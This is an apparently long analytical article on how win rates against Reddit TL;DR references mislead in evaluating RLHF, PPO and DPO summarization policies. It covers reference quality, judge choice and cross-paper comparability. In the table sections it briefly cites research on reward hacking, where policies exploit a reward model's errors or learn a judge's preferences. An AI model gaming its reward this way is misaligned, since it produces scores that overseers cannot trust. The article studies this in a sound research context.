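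Changing the baseline had a similar effect in Lee and colleagues' experiments. Their RLAIF and RLHF policies had win rates 7 or 8 percentage points higher against the posters' TL;DRs than against the supervised model's summaries, while the difference between the two policies stayed at 1 or 2 points. None of these figures is corrected for length, so some of the increase may come from the TL;DRs' length rather than their quality.

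### Uneven references

Suppose a policy is always one nat better than the average reference. If all the references are equally good, it wins 73% of the time. If half of them are two nats above the average and half are two nats below, it wins 27% against the better half and 95% against the worse half, or 61% overall. Compared with 73%, its win rate rises 22 points against the weak references but falls 46 points against the strong ones, because it was already winning most comparisons and had less room to rise than to fall.

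References whose quality follows a bell curve have a milder effect. If the policy's average advantage is $\Delta$ and the references have a standard deviation of $s$, the win rate is approximately

$$\mathrm{WR} \approx \sigma\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{1+\pi s^2/8}}\right)$$

With $\Delta = 1$ and $s = 2$, this gives a win rate of about 65% instead of 73%. The win rate of a policy one nat worse than the average reference would rise from 27% to about 35%. A policy equal to the average reference stays at 50%, so symmetric spread alone can't raise a losing policy's win rate above 50%.

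The same win rate can therefore correspond to quite different advantages. OpenAI's 6.7-billion-parameter human-feedback model scored 70% before length correction. That implies an advantage of 0.85 nats if the references are all equally good, but about 1.4 nats if their quality has a standard deviation of 2 nats.

A standard deviation of 2 is a guess, but a plausible one. Huang and colleagues ran their reward models on OpenAI's validation comparisons and got scores with standard deviations of 1.4 to 1.9, depending on model size. Those comparisons include many models' summaries as well as references, and they cover different posts, whose scores aren't strictly comparable.

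The gap between two summaries of the same post is a better guide. In the four examples from their paper shown earlier, the PPO summary scored 2.6 higher than the reference on average, with a standard deviation of 2.0. A constant lead of 2.6 would give a win rate of 93%, but the four actual leads give an average of 84%. Four examples are far too few for an estimate. Some of the variation also comes from the PPO summaries, which are better on some posts than on others, and this lowers a high win rate in the same way as uneven references.

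The effects of weak and uneven references can nearly cancel. If the references are 0.5 nats worse than sound ones on average, and their quality has a standard deviation of 2 nats, a policy one nat better than sound references wins about 71.5% of the time, close to the 73% it would win against uniformly sound ones. A plausible win rate is therefore not evidence that the references are good.

### When a quarter of the references are defective

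A bell curve treats very good and very bad references as equally common. The examples in the dataset suggest something more lopsided: most TL;DRs are usable, and a minority leave out the point or make no sense without the post. If a share $d$ of the references is defective, the overall win rate is a weighted average of the win rates against sound and defective references:

$$\mathrm{WR} = (1-d)\,w_{\text{sound}} + d\,w_{\text{defective}}$$

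Suppose that a quarter of the references are defective and that any reasonable policy beats 95% of those. The first figure is close to Bommasani and Cardie's rough estimate that at least 20% of a less filtered version of the dataset was substantially below par.

Take two policies that win 40% and 55% of the time against sound references. Their overall win rates are

$$0.75 \times 40\% + 0.25 \times 95\% \approx 54\%, \qquad 0.75 \times 55\% + 0.25 \times 95\% = 65\%$$

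The weaker policy now seems to beat human writers, although it usually loses to a poster who has written a sound summary. The 15-point gap between the policies has shrunk to 11. Other shares of defective references give these results:

| Defective references | Weaker policy | Stronger policy | Gap | Win rate against sound references that yields 50% overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 55% | 15 | 50% |
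| 10% | 45.5% | 59% | 13.5 | 45% |
| 25% | 54% | 65% | 11 | 35% |
| 40% | 62% | 71% | 9 | 20% |

A policy can score well without writing better summaries than a competent poster. If it exactly matches the quality of the sound references and never writes a defective summary, it wins 50% of comparisons against the three quarters of references that are sound and 95% against the rest, or 61% overall. OpenAI's 1.3-billion-parameter model also scored 61% in 2020. Reliability alone could produce such a score, but the inputs here are invented, so the match doesn't prove that the model was only as good as a competent poster. Reliability is a real advantage over Reddit posters as a group, but it is different from writing better summaries than a competent poster does.

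### The gap between two methods

Most papers care less about the posters than about whether a new training method beats an old one. The difference between two policies' win rates is also a weighted average:

$$\mathrm{WR}_B - \mathrm{WR}_A = (1-d)\,\big(w^B_{\text{sound}} - w^A_{\text{sound}}\big) + d\,\big(w^B_{\text{defective}} - w^A_{\text{defective}}\big)$$

In the example, both policies beat 95% of the defective references, so those posts add nothing to the gap between them, and it shrinks by a quarter. If the weaker policy beats only 75% of the defective references, it scores 49% overall and the gap widens to 16 points. If it beats 80% of them, the gap stays at 15 points.

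A weaker policy could well do worse against defective references than a reliable one if it sometimes writes defective summaries itself. A supervised model is the obvious example, because it learns from the posters' TL;DRs, including their faults. If it imitated them perfectly, a quarter of its summaries would be defective. If two defective summaries are evenly matched, it would win 39% of the time against sound references, 84% against defective ones, and 50% overall. The reliable policy that scores 61% is 11 points ahead of it against both kinds of reference, so in this case the defective references raise both policies' win rates without changing the gap.

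A policy nearly always beats weak reference TL;DRs more often than good ones, so weak references exaggerate how well it writes compared with people. They may shrink, widen or preserve the gap between two methods, and an evaluator can't tell which from the overall win rates. To find out, the evaluator can have someone rate a sample of the references without seeing any policy's output, then report win rates separately for the good and bad ones.

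### Loss of resolution near 100%

As a policy's win rate approaches 100%, further improvements barely change it. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a small improvement in quality raises the win rate $p$ in proportion to $p(1-p)$, which is largest at 50% and falls to zero at 100%. The error bar also shrinks, but more slowly, so detecting the same improvement takes more posts.

| Win rate before | After improving by 0.5 nats | Gain in points | Posts needed to detect a small improvement, relative to 50% |
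|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 62% | 12 | 1 |
| 80% | 87% | 7 | 1.6 times |
| 90% | 94% | 4 | 2.8 times |
| 95% | 97% | 2 | 5.3 times |

*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem with chatbots. It compared 22 models on a benchmark of 750 user requests, using each model in turn as the fixed opponent, or "anchor". It calls a request informative about two models if the judge gives them different verdicts against the anchor. The strongest model, OpenAI's o3, beat all the others on about 500 requests. With o3 as the anchor, 45% of requests on average were informative about a given pair of models, compared with 61% for the best anchor, o3 Mini.

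For the TL;DRs, the more likely problem is that they are too weak an opponent. *Language Model Council* (2024), a benchmark that ranks chatbots on subjective tasks, first used a version of GPT-4 as the fixed opponent. Other models beat it very often, which the paper attributes to its short responses, which averaged 173 words against a suggested limit of 250. The paper found that a weak opponent separates the top models poorly, and switched to another model that had a more varied mix of wins and losses.

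Don-Yehiya and colleagues also calculated that if one model does better on 55% of the informative samples, a one-sided test needs 617 of them to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With the TL;DRs as the baseline, two policies with win rates of 47.5% and 52.5% would get different verdicts on about half the posts if their results were independent, so the test would need about 1,230 posts. Two policies that differ about as much in quality but have win rates of 94.5% and 95.5% would get different verdicts on fewer than 10% of posts, so the test would need about 6,500 posts, nearly all of the 6,553 in OpenAI's test split.

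Most published policies have not reached that point. GPT-3.5 preferred summaries from Huang and colleagues' best policy to the TL;DRs nearly 80% of the time, and the 2026 paper on real-time reward models reports a win rate of 81.6%. At these win rates, an evaluator needs roughly 1.6 times as many posts as at 50%.

Judging errors can also cap the win rate below 100%. If a judge picks the better summary 84% of the time, as the simple calculation for OpenAI's labelers suggested, even a policy whose summaries are all better than the references would have a win rate of only 84%. Judges probably make fewer mistakes when one summary is much better, so the true ceiling should be higher.

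### Does beating the TL;DRs make a model superhuman?

An early objection to this inference appeared in an online discussion titled *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, about OpenAI's results. A summary there, drafted for the AI safety research digest Alignment Newsletter, stated that people did prefer the model's summaries to the references, but that this does not make the model superhuman because the references vary in quality.

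The calculations support the objection. If the references have a standard deviation of 2, a policy with a 70% win rate would still write a worse summary than the poster on about a quarter of posts. A win rate above 50% means judges usually prefer the policy's summary to the poster's. To show that the policy exceeds what people can do, its summaries would have to beat those of people who were trying to meet the judges' criteria.

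OpenAI's experiments provide evidence that people can write better summaries than the typical TL;DR. According to *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, the OpenAI blog post that announced the results, the best samples from its trained policies had about the same predicted reward as the 99th percentile of the references. A few posters had therefore written summaries that scored about as well as those samples. Scores on different posts are hard to compare, though, and those posters may have had easier posts to summarize.

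The editing experiment gives more direct evidence. Labelers made minimal edits to improve either references or a supervised model's summaries, and other labelers, who didn't know which version was edited, preferred the edited one about 85% of the time. So people could improve many of these summaries with little effort. The 85% is not comparable with a policy's 70%, because an edited summary is nearly identical to the original and even a slight improvement can determine which one labelers prefer. Stiennon and colleagues didn't report a comparison between edited references and the human-feedback model, which would have tested the claim about human ability more directly.

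Weak references don't prove that the models are worse than people, either. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) criticizes claims of superhuman performance across natural language understanding, partly because of how researchers create the human data. It also concludes that such benchmarks don't justify claiming that humans are still better. Similarly, a 70% win rate against TL;DRs doesn't establish whether models or people write better summaries.

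Another commenter in the *Learning to summarize with human feedback* discussion said that the labelers in the final evaluation were apparently the same people whose choices had trained the reward model. The commenter was therefore not surprised that they preferred the resulting policy to a model trained without their choices, and called this a variant of evaluating on training data.

The labelers' personal tastes probably don't explain the whole result. They followed detailed instructions and often agreed with the researchers. GPT-3.5, which supplied none of the training labels, also chose the reproduced policies' summaries over the TL;DRs by a wide margin. But its prompt used the same criteria as OpenAI's labelers, so its choices don't show that readers with other priorities would agree.

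### Can a weak opponent still rank policies?

Weak and uneven TL;DRs can still serve as a baseline for comparing policies within a paper. Each policy is compared with the same TL;DRs, so if the setup is otherwise identical, the policy with the higher win rate should be the better one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this always holds when the references are all of the same quality, however low. It also holds when their quality varies, if one policy is better than the other by the same amount on every post.

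The chatbot experiments give this defense some support. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a judge compare all 22 models with each other on every request, then checked how well each fixed opponent reproduced the resulting ranking. Of the 231 pairs of models, only 5 were in the wrong order with the best opponent, Gemma 3 27B. The worst opponent, o3, led to 21 errors, which still left 91% of the pairs in the right order.

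However, those 22 models differed widely in ability, while a paper on training methods typically compares close variants of one model, which are easier to misrank. The choice of opponent also mattered more when the resulting rankings were checked against one based on human votes. Switching from the worst opponent to the best raised the rank correlation with the human ranking by 0.18 to 0.31, depending on the judge. Switching from the worst of the five judges to the best, with all pairs of models compared, raised it by 0.18. An evaluator who chooses only the judge carefully may therefore overlook an equally large source of error.

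The defense fails if one policy does better against sound references and another does better against defective ones. Suppose policy A beats 55% of the sound references and 75% of the defective ones, while policy B beats 50% and 95%. If a quarter of the references are defective, A wins 60% overall and B wins about 61%. B ranks higher, although A wins more often against sound references. B might be the better choice for someone who mainly wants to avoid bad summaries, but the overall win rates don't show this trade-off.

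It also fails near 100%, where the policies' results differ on too few posts, and when the win rates come from papers with different judges, prompts or filters. Even within one setup, judges' preferences can be intransitive, so the policy that beats the TL;DRs more often may lose to the other policy in a direct comparison.

### Training against the same opponent

The TL;DRs were also used in the training that the win rate is supposed to evaluate. The roughly 28,200 comparisons between a reference and a model's summary made up 44% of the training data for OpenAI's final reward models. In about 21,500 of these, the summary came from a supervised model. In the other 6,800 or so, it came from a policy already optimized with an earlier reward model, which makes these comparisons almost the same kind as those in the final evaluation.

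The reward model therefore had many chances to learn why labelers prefer a model's summary to the poster's. For example, if labelers often reject a TL;DR because it leaves out the question, the reward model learns to favor summaries that include it, and PPO trains the policy to write them. The policy is thus partly trained to beat the kind of summary it is later compared with. The evaluation uses new posts, so the policy isn't memorizing answers, and including the question is a real improvement. But some of the policy's advantage may depend on faults that are more common in TL;DRs than in other human summaries.

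Models from outside OpenAI also learned from comparisons that included TL;DRs. Huang and colleagues trained their reward models and DPO policies on the comparisons OpenAI released. Lee and colleagues had a language model choose between the summaries in the same dataset, so even the policy they trained without human preferences learned from such comparisons.

OpenAI's results on news articles suggest that the advantage isn't limited to comparisons with TL;DRs. The reward models weren't trained on the CNN/DM highlights, yet labelers rated the 6.7-billion-parameter human-feedback model's summaries above them after OpenAI adjusted for length. Without the adjustment, the much longer highlights scored higher, 5.54 against 5.25 on the 7-point scale. This is only a partial test, because the highlights share two of the TL;DRs' main faults, missing context and added facts. A policy that learned to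 avoid those faults on Reddit would have the same advantage on news.

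## Why win rates from different papers are hard to compare

Rafailov and colleagues reported in 2023 that their PPO policy beat the posters' TL;DRs 57% of the time. A year later, Huang and colleagues reported nearly 80% for theirs. The two teams started from different base models, trained them differently, and used different judges with different instructions. Each of these choices can change a win rate, so the gap of roughly 23 points doesn't measure how much PPO improved.

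### Published scores for supervised models, PPO and DPO

The table below lists published win rates for supervised models, PPO, DPO and some closely related methods. Two of its sources compare training algorithms. *Back to Basics* (2024) tested whether simpler reinforcement learning algorithms could match PPO. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tested a way to keep policies from exploiting the reward model's errors.

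Scores are percentages. "Concise" is the prompt in which Rafailov and colleagues asked for precise and concise summaries. A dash means the paper doesn't give the detail next to its results.

| Paper | Base model | Opponent | Judge | Prompt | Temperature | Posts | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | OpenAI models, 1.3B to 13B | Posters' TL;DRs | Trained labelers | Labeling instructions | 0 | Validation posts kept for final tests | Supervised 13B: 43; PPO 1.3B: 61; PPO 6.7B: 70 |
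| Rafailov and colleagues | GPT-J, 6B | Posters' TL;DRs | GPT-4, March 2023 version | Concise | 0 | Test posts | PPO: 57; DPO: 61 |
| Lee and colleagues | PaLM 2 XS | Posters' TL;DRs | Human raters | Rank summaries, no ties | — | Test posts | RLHF: 80; RLAIF: 79 |
| Huang and colleagues | Pythia, 6.9B | Posters' TL;DRs | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Concise, altered | — | Validation posts | Best PPO: nearly 80 |
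| *Back to Basics* | Pythia, 6.9B | Probably posters' TL;DRs | GPT-4 | Concise | 0 | 1,000 test posts | PPO: 67.6; DPO: 66.6 |
| Xu and colleagues | Pythia, 2.8B | Probably posters' TL;DRs | GPT-4 | — | — | — | Supervised: 48.5; PPO: 57.3; DPO: 61.2 |
| *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | Pythia, 6.9B | — | GPT-4.1 Nano | — | — | — | Supervised: 46.4; Dr.GRPO: 87.3 |

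Lee and colleagues trained their policies with a version of REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm than PPO, so their 79% and 80% win rates are not PPO scores. Their raters also ranked several summaries of each post at once, and the win rates come from those rankings. A rater may judge two summaries differently when a third is shown with them.

*Back to Basics* compares its models' summaries with "reference SFT completions", which could mean either the supervised model's summaries or the reference summaries in its training data. The paper later calls them the "original completions", which fits the posters' TL;DRs better. It also reports results for the checkpoint with the highest reward on its test posts and calculates win rates on those same posts, so the win rates may be slightly too high.

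The last row has a score for Dr.GRPO, another reinforcement learning algorithm, instead of PPO or DPO, but it also has one of the few recent scores for a supervised model. The caption of the paper's table doesn't name the opponent. The opponent probably wasn't the supervised model, which would score about 50% against itself.

### Three opponents under one name

"Win rate on TL;DR" can refer to comparisons with the poster's own line, with the supervised model's summary, or with the summary that labelers preferred in OpenAI's comparison file. The following results show each kind of opponent, though the last row is from dialogue:

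| Opponent | Paper and task | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Posters' TL;DRs | Lee and colleagues, Reddit posts | RLAIF: 79; RLHF: 80 |
| Supervised model's summaries | Lee and colleagues, Reddit posts | RLAIF: 71; RLHF: 73 |
| Preferred answers in the preference data | *Back to Basics*, dialogue | PPO: 29.2; DPO: 39.0; RLOO: 43.7 |

The first two rows cover the same policies and the same kind of human evaluation, so the difference between them comes from the opponent. The third row uses Anthropic's dialogue dataset, which has no separate set of reference answers. Because the task is also different, that row's low scores don't show how much harder it is to beat a preferred answer. *C2-DPO* and Park and colleagues' paper on length both used preferred summaries as the opponent for Reddit posts.

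A rough calculation shows why a preferred summary should be harder to beat. Suppose that both candidates come from the same supervised model and that the quality of its summaries has a standard deviation of one nat. If labelers choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, the summary they prefer is on average about 0.36 nats better than a typical one. A policy that wins 65% of the time against a typical summary would then win only about

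$$\sigma(0.62 - 0.36) \approx 56\%$$

against the preferred ones. The real effect depends on who wrote the two candidates, and that varies a great deal. Huang and colleagues counted 47 different pairings of summary sources in the training part of the comparison file and 241 in the validation part. The preferred summary may be a poster's TL;DR on one post and an optimized policy's output on the next.

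Some papers report win rates against more than one kind of baseline. Xu and colleagues report 61.2% for DPO on Reddit posts "vs ref" and 51.5% on dialogue "vs chosen", in adjacent columns. In Rafailov and colleagues' human study, DPO's 58% is a win rate against PPO, which is easy to confuse with the 57% and 61% that PPO and DPO scored against the TL;DRs.

When a paper reports one model's win rates against two opponents, readers can estimate how those opponents compare with each other. Lee and colleagues' RLHF policy won 80% of the time against the TL;DRs, a lead of 1.39 nats under the Bradley–Terry model, and 73% against the supervised model, a lead of 0.99. The supervised model should therefore lead the TL;DRs by about 0.4 nats, or a win rate of about 60%. The RLAIF win rates give nearly the same estimate.

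Supervised models in the other papers scored between 42% and 49%, so Lee and colleagues' policies probably started from stronger models. Their 80% is 19 points above Xu and colleagues' 61.2% for DPO. But the same method gives that DPO policy a win rate of about 63% against its own supervised model, only 10 points below the 73% for RLHF. Much of that 19-point gap may come from the starting models, or from differences in how human raters and GPT-4 judge summaries, rather than from preference training.

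### The same algorithm at the same size

Huang and colleagues and *Back to Basics* both trained PPO policies from 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia models, yet their scores differ by about 12 points. Their setups differ in many ways:

| | Huang and colleagues | *Back to Basics* |
|---|---|---|
| PPO win rate | Nearly 80% | 67.6% |
| Judge | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
| Prompt emphasizes | Accuracy, coverage, coherence | Precision, concision |
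| Posts | Validation split | 1,000 test posts, none over 448 tokens |
| Supervised training | One pass through the data | Two passes |
| PPO training | 1,000,000 summaries | 600 steps, 512 summaries per batch |
| Penalty for leaving the supervised model ($\beta$) | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| PPO learning rate | 0.000003 | 0.000001 |
| Policy reported | Best run | Checkpoint with the highest test reward |

The two papers differ in how long they trained PPO, in which model judged the summaries, and in several other ways, so the difference in win rates can't be attributed to longer training or to GPT-3.5 being a more lenient judge. Length might also contribute, but *Back to Basics* gives average lengths only for dialogue, where PPO's answers averaged 17 tokens and DPO's 104.

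Another team could separate some of these causes by generating summaries from the checkpoints that Huang and colleagues released and having GPT-4 judge those summaries with the concise prompt. A change in the score on the same summaries and posts would come from the judge and its prompt. Any remaining gap would come from the policies or the choice of posts.

DPO's scores vary less, from 61% for Rafailov and colleagues to 66.6% in *Back to Basics*, but three scores are too few to conclude that DPO results are more reproducible. The order of the two algorithms also changes, with DPO ahead by about four points in two of the papers and PPO ahead by one in *Back to Basics*. A one-point lead on 1,000 posts is well within sampling error, so *Back to Basics* doesn't reproduce DPO's lead, but it doesn't show that PPO is better either.

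### What happens when only the judge changes

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* provides the clearest evidence about judges. It reports scores for the same trained checkpoints of one-billion-parameter policies under three judges: Skywork, a reward model; GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model; and Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. SignCert-PO is the paper's new training method.

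| Training method | Skywork | GPT-4.1 Nano | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| UWO | 6.1 | — | 3.5 |
| Dr.GRPO | 21.0 | 28.6 | 13.3 |
| BSPO | 40.4 | — | 21.9 |
| AdvPO | 47.0 | — | 25.1 |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0 | 78.5 | 43.7 |

The best method's win rate ranges from 43.7% to 78.5% depending only on the judge. It is above 50% with two of the judges but below 50% with Gemma. Yet Skywork and Gemma rank all five methods in the same order, so both give the same answer about which method is best.

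The table also shows that readers can't convert one judge's scores into another's by subtracting a fixed amount. Replacing Skywork with Gemma lowers the score by 22 points for AdvPO, 16 for SignCert-PO and 8 for Dr.GRPO. Some of this variation is expected, because a given change in quality has less effect on a win rate far from 50%. But the drops are still uneven on the Bradley–Terry scale, which accounts for this effect, at about 0.97, 0.66 and 0.55 nats. The gap between the judges' scores therefore seems to depend partly on the method being judged.

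GPT-4.1 Nano scored the new method 18.5 points higher than Skywork did, even though Skywork also labeled the preference data in these experiments. A judge's connection to the training data is a reason for caution, but readers can't use it to predict whether that judge's score will be higher or lower than another's.

### Other changes that papers isolated

When Rafailov and colleagues switched their GPT-4 judge from the simple prompt to the concise one, the win rate rose by 7 points for their DPO policy and 5 points for their supervised policy. Both policies were compared with PPO, so the effect against TL;DRs could be different.

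Model size also affects win rates. In OpenAI's 2020 work, PPO's win rate rose from 61% at 1.3 billion parameters to 70% at 6.7 billion. A similar effect could explain a good part of the 10-point gap between PPO in *Back to Basics*, with 6.9 billion parameters, and PPO in Xu and colleagues' paper, with 2.8 billion. But OpenAI used human judges and different models, so readers can't use its 9-point increase to adjust the newer scores.

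Training runs also differ by chance. The 2026 reward-hacking paper trained its policies with three random seeds, and Dr.GRPO's win rate under Skywork had a standard deviation of 5.4 points. If two teams each trained such a policy once, with exactly the same recipe and judge, the difference between their scores would have a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{2} \times 5.4 \approx 7.6$$

points. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread, and most of the other methods varied less. Still, an algorithm's score can move by several points between papers without any difference in how the teams trained or evaluated it.

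Readers can't add these effects together to explain a particular gap, because the effect of one choice depends on the others and each measurement above comes from a single setup. For example, a prompt that rewards concision may lower the win rate of a policy with long summaries by several points without affecting another policy's.

### Two changes can look like one

Win rates can be hard to compare even within one paper, because experiments may differ in several ways. With GPT-4.1 Nano as the judge, Dr.GRPO scores 28.6% in the 2026 paper's one-billion-parameter experiment and 87.3% in its 6.9-billion-parameter experiment. The two experiments differ in training data as well as model size. The smaller policies' training data was based on Skywork's preferences, while the larger policies' data was based on GPT-4.1 Nano's. The larger policies may have done better partly because they learned the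 preferences of the model that later judged them. The 6.9-billion-parameter results also come from a single seed.

Rafailov and colleagues provide another example. They took the DPO and PPO policies they had trained on Reddit posts and tested them on CNN/DM news articles. They kept GPT-4 as the judge and changed only the words "forum post" in the prompt to "news article". The win rates against the human-written summaries fell sharply:

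| Policy at temperature 0 | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 61% | 36% |
| PPO | 57% | 26% |

The policies, the judge and nearly all of the prompt stayed the same, so they can't explain the fall in win rates, but the texts and the references both changed. The policies had never been trained on news, and the news highlights are much longer than Reddit TL;DRs. The experiment can't show how much of the drop comes from worse summaries and how much from different references. It does show that DPO kept its lead over PPO on unfamiliar texts, which was the purpose of the test.

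### Separating the references from everything else

If two papers use the same test posts, they also use the same TL;DRs. The references are then equally weak or strong in both papers, and a difference in reference quality can't explain why one paper's score is higher. A simplified version of the Bradley–Terry model makes it easier to see what can. For a judge $j$,

$$\mathrm{WR}_j \approx \sigma\big(q_j(\text{policy}) - q_j(\text{references})\big)$$

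where $q_j$ is the average quality that the judge sees in a set of summaries. Changing the base model, the training method or the temperature affects only the first term. So does making the policy's summaries longer, because the references keep their length.

Changing the judge or the prompt affects the ratings of both the model's summaries and the TL;DRs. A judge that gives more weight to coverage may rate the same TL;DRs lower than one that gives more weight to brevity. This difference comes from the standard of judgment, but it can change the win rate just as weaker references would.

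Different papers often use slightly different posts. Huang and colleagues used the validation split and others used the test split, but OpenAI filtered both in the same way, so the average quality of the references should be similar. *Back to Basics* and Xu and colleagues also left out posts whose prompts exceeded 448 tokens. This could change the average quality a little if people write better or worse TL;DRs for long posts, which neither paper tested.

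The version of the dataset is a bigger concern, because TL;DRs from before OpenAI's second round of filtering are easier to beat.

### Where the baseline scores come from

Most papers introduce a new method and compare it with PPO and DPO. The comparison is much more informative if the same team trained all the policies and tested them together. Otherwise, the new method's lead may come from any of the differences described above.

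Xu and colleagues don't say whether they trained the PPO and DPO policies in their table. Their appendix describes how they trained the supervised model and the reward model but gives no settings for PPO or DPO. Their scores of 57.3% and 61.2% round to the 57% and 61% that Rafailov and colleagues reported for a different base model more than twice the size. The match could be a coincidence, and the extra decimal place suggests the figures weren't simply copied. Either way, the match isn't evidence that the two evaluations are equivalent, because the effects of a smaller model and a more lenient judge could cancel out.

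Value Gradient Flow, the paper's new method, scores 68.1%, but it has an advantage at test time that has little to do with training. For each post, it starts with five candidate summaries, adjusts them to raise their reward model scores, and submits the one that scores highest. A normal PPO or DPO policy writes one summary. The paper's best-of-N baseline is a fairer comparison because it also generates several candidates and uses the reward model to select one. That baseline scores 58.3%, so selection alone probably doesn't explain the new method's lead.

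Even when a team retrains the baselines, their scores depend on how well the team runs them. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) trained PPO on 300,000 samples but reports DPO after 100,000, because DPO did worse with longer training. This is fair to DPO, but another team that trained DPO for as long as PPO would report a lower DPO score. The paper also compares its method with one that had no public code, so the researchers wrote their own version from the published description.

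Differences between methods may not carry over from one paper to another. In *Back to Basics*, RLOO had a win rate of 77.9% and PPO 67.6%. RLOO samples several summaries of each post, four in this case, and compares each one's reward with the average reward of the others. *REBEL* (2024), which introduced another alternative to PPO, also used GPT-4 to compare policies with human references. In its tests with 2.8-billion-parameter models, PPO and the four-sample version of RLOO had comparable win rates. Model size could explain the different results, or one team may have tuned PPO better than the other.

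### A test for comparing two published scores

To decide whether two win rates belong side by side, check the following in order:

1. Are both scores against the posters' TL;DRs, from the same filtered version of the dataset? If one is against a supervised model or a preferred summary, the scores aren't comparable.
2. Did both papers use the same version of the judge and the same prompt? If not, compare only how each paper ranks its own policies.
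3. Did they use the same posts, or random samples from the same split with the same limit on post length?
4. Did the policies write under the same conditions? Check the temperature, the token limit, the number of candidates per post and the average length of the summaries.
5. Is the difference larger than the sampling error and the usual variation between training runs?

If two win rates pass all five checks, a reader can use them to compare the two policies. To attribute the difference to the training method, the reader also needs to know that both teams used the same base model, supervised model and preference data, and tuned their methods with similar care.

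No two papers in the table of published scores clearly pass all the checks. Rafailov and colleagues and *Back to Basics* come closest, since both used GPT-4, the concise prompt, temperature 0 and test posts. However, *Back to Basics* doesn't specify the version of GPT-4, and the fifth check depends on the number of posts. DPO scored 5.6 points higher in *Back to Basics*. If Rafailov and colleagues had used the whole test split, the standard error of that difference would be about 1.6 points, and sampling error would be unlikely to explain it. With 256 posts, the standard error would be 3.4 points, and a 95% interval for the difference would include zero. Even a clear difference wouldn't show that one team's version of DPO was better, because the teams used different base models.

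When two win rates aren't comparable, the best remedy is to run one paper's policy through the other paper's evaluation. Huang and colleagues did this by generating summaries with OpenAI's released 1.3-billion-parameter model, and they report that their own 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter policies outperformed it. This is better evidence of progress than comparing their win rate of nearly 80%, as judged by GPT-3.5, with the 61% that OpenAI's labelers gave a 1.3-billion-parameter model in 2020.

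## Using model outputs as the baseline, or no baseline

Instead of comparing a policy's summaries with the posters' TL;DRs, an evaluator can compare them with summaries from the supervised model, a competing policy, or one fixed strong model, or score them without a baseline. Papers mostly use these alternatives to isolate the effect of preference training, compare two methods directly, save on judging costs, or study reward models under controlled conditions, not because of the quality of the TL;DRs. Some of these evaluations still depend on the TL;DRs, because the judge reads the poster's TL;DR before scoring.

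### The supervised model

Preference training usually starts from the supervised model, so a policy's win rate against that model measures how much the training improved its summaries. The comparison takes little extra work, because the team already has the model and only needs to generate one more summary per post.

*Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve alignment* uses this win rate as its main measure. The paper's method, XRLHF, finds summaries that a reward model scores poorly and traces them to the human choices that probably led to them. It then makes the policy's own reward model unlearn those choices and trains the policy further. The team applied it to policies trained with PPO and with ReMax, another reinforcement learning algorithm. Two judges, an openly available reward model and GPT-4, compared the results with the supervised model's summaries:

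| Win rate over the supervised model | Pythia 2.8B, reward model | Pythia 2.8B, GPT-4 | Llama 2 7B, reward model | Llama 2 7B, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 65.8 | 70.4 | 63.6 | 68.4 |
| ReMax | 62.7 | 71.2 | 69.6 | 67.9 |
| PPO with XRLHF | 76.8 | 79.2 | 75.2 | 72.5 |
| ReMax with XRLHF | 75.6 | 80.4 | 77.4 | 78.1 |

XRLHF improved every policy by 4 to 13 points under both judges, GPT-4 and the reward model. The two judges rank PPO and ReMax in opposite orders, and both orders reverse when the base model changes. GPT-4's scores for the two algorithms differ by less than a point, so its ranking means little. The reward model is the less independent judge, because the team also used it to select the poor summaries that XRLHF was meant to fix. XRLHF's average gain was 11 points under the reward model and 8 under GPT-4.

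The main weakness of this baseline is that the supervised model differs from team to team. In their Value Gradient Flow paper, Xu and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on about 116,000 posts, and it had a win rate of 48.5% against the TL;DRs. The XRLHF team trained a supervised model of the same size on only a fifth of its roughly 93,000 training examples, so that model may be weaker. A weaker supervised model raises a policy's win rate, just as weaker TL;DRs do. Papers that use this baseline should also report how often the supervised model beats the TL;DRs.

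To isolate the gain from preference training, a comparison must also use the policy's own starting model as the baseline. *Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* compares policies of two sizes with the same two-billion-parameter supervised model. Standard PPO wins 84.8% of the time with a two-billion-parameter policy and 94.8% with a seven-billion-parameter one. Both policies use the same training method, so the extra 10 points come from the larger model.

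The supervised model is also too weak a baseline to separate the larger policies. The policy trained with the paper's new penalty and the one trained with standard PPO both have a 94.8% win rate against it. Against the smaller PPO policy, a stronger opponent, the new method scores 71.2% and standard PPO 66.8%. If each figure rests on 250 posts, the standard error of that difference is about 4 points, so the result suggests an advantage for the new method but doesn't establish one.

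A policy's score can vary even more between opponents. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) trained a LLaMA model to write more factually consistent summaries of Reddit posts and had ChatGPT judge their overall quality. The policy appears to win 43.4% of the time against the supervised model, 39.2% against a policy trained on human preferences, and 74.6% against another preference-training method. If the paper had reported only the last comparison, readers could have concluded that the method greatly improved overall quality.

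### Comparing two policies directly

The question in most papers on training methods is whether a new method is better than an old one. The direct way to find out is to show the judge both policies' summaries of the same post. This also takes fewer verdicts than comparing each policy with a third opponent. Suppose the policies differ in quality by a small amount $\delta$ and each is about even with the third opponent. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the direct win rate differs from 50% by about $\delta/4$, and the two win rates against the third opponent differ from each other by about the same amount. But if the verdicts are independent, the difference between two win rates has a standard error $\sqrt{2}$ times larger, so detecting it takes twice as many posts. Each post needs two verdicts, which makes four times as many verdicts in total. If both policies beat the third opponent about 80%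 of the time, it takes about six times as many.

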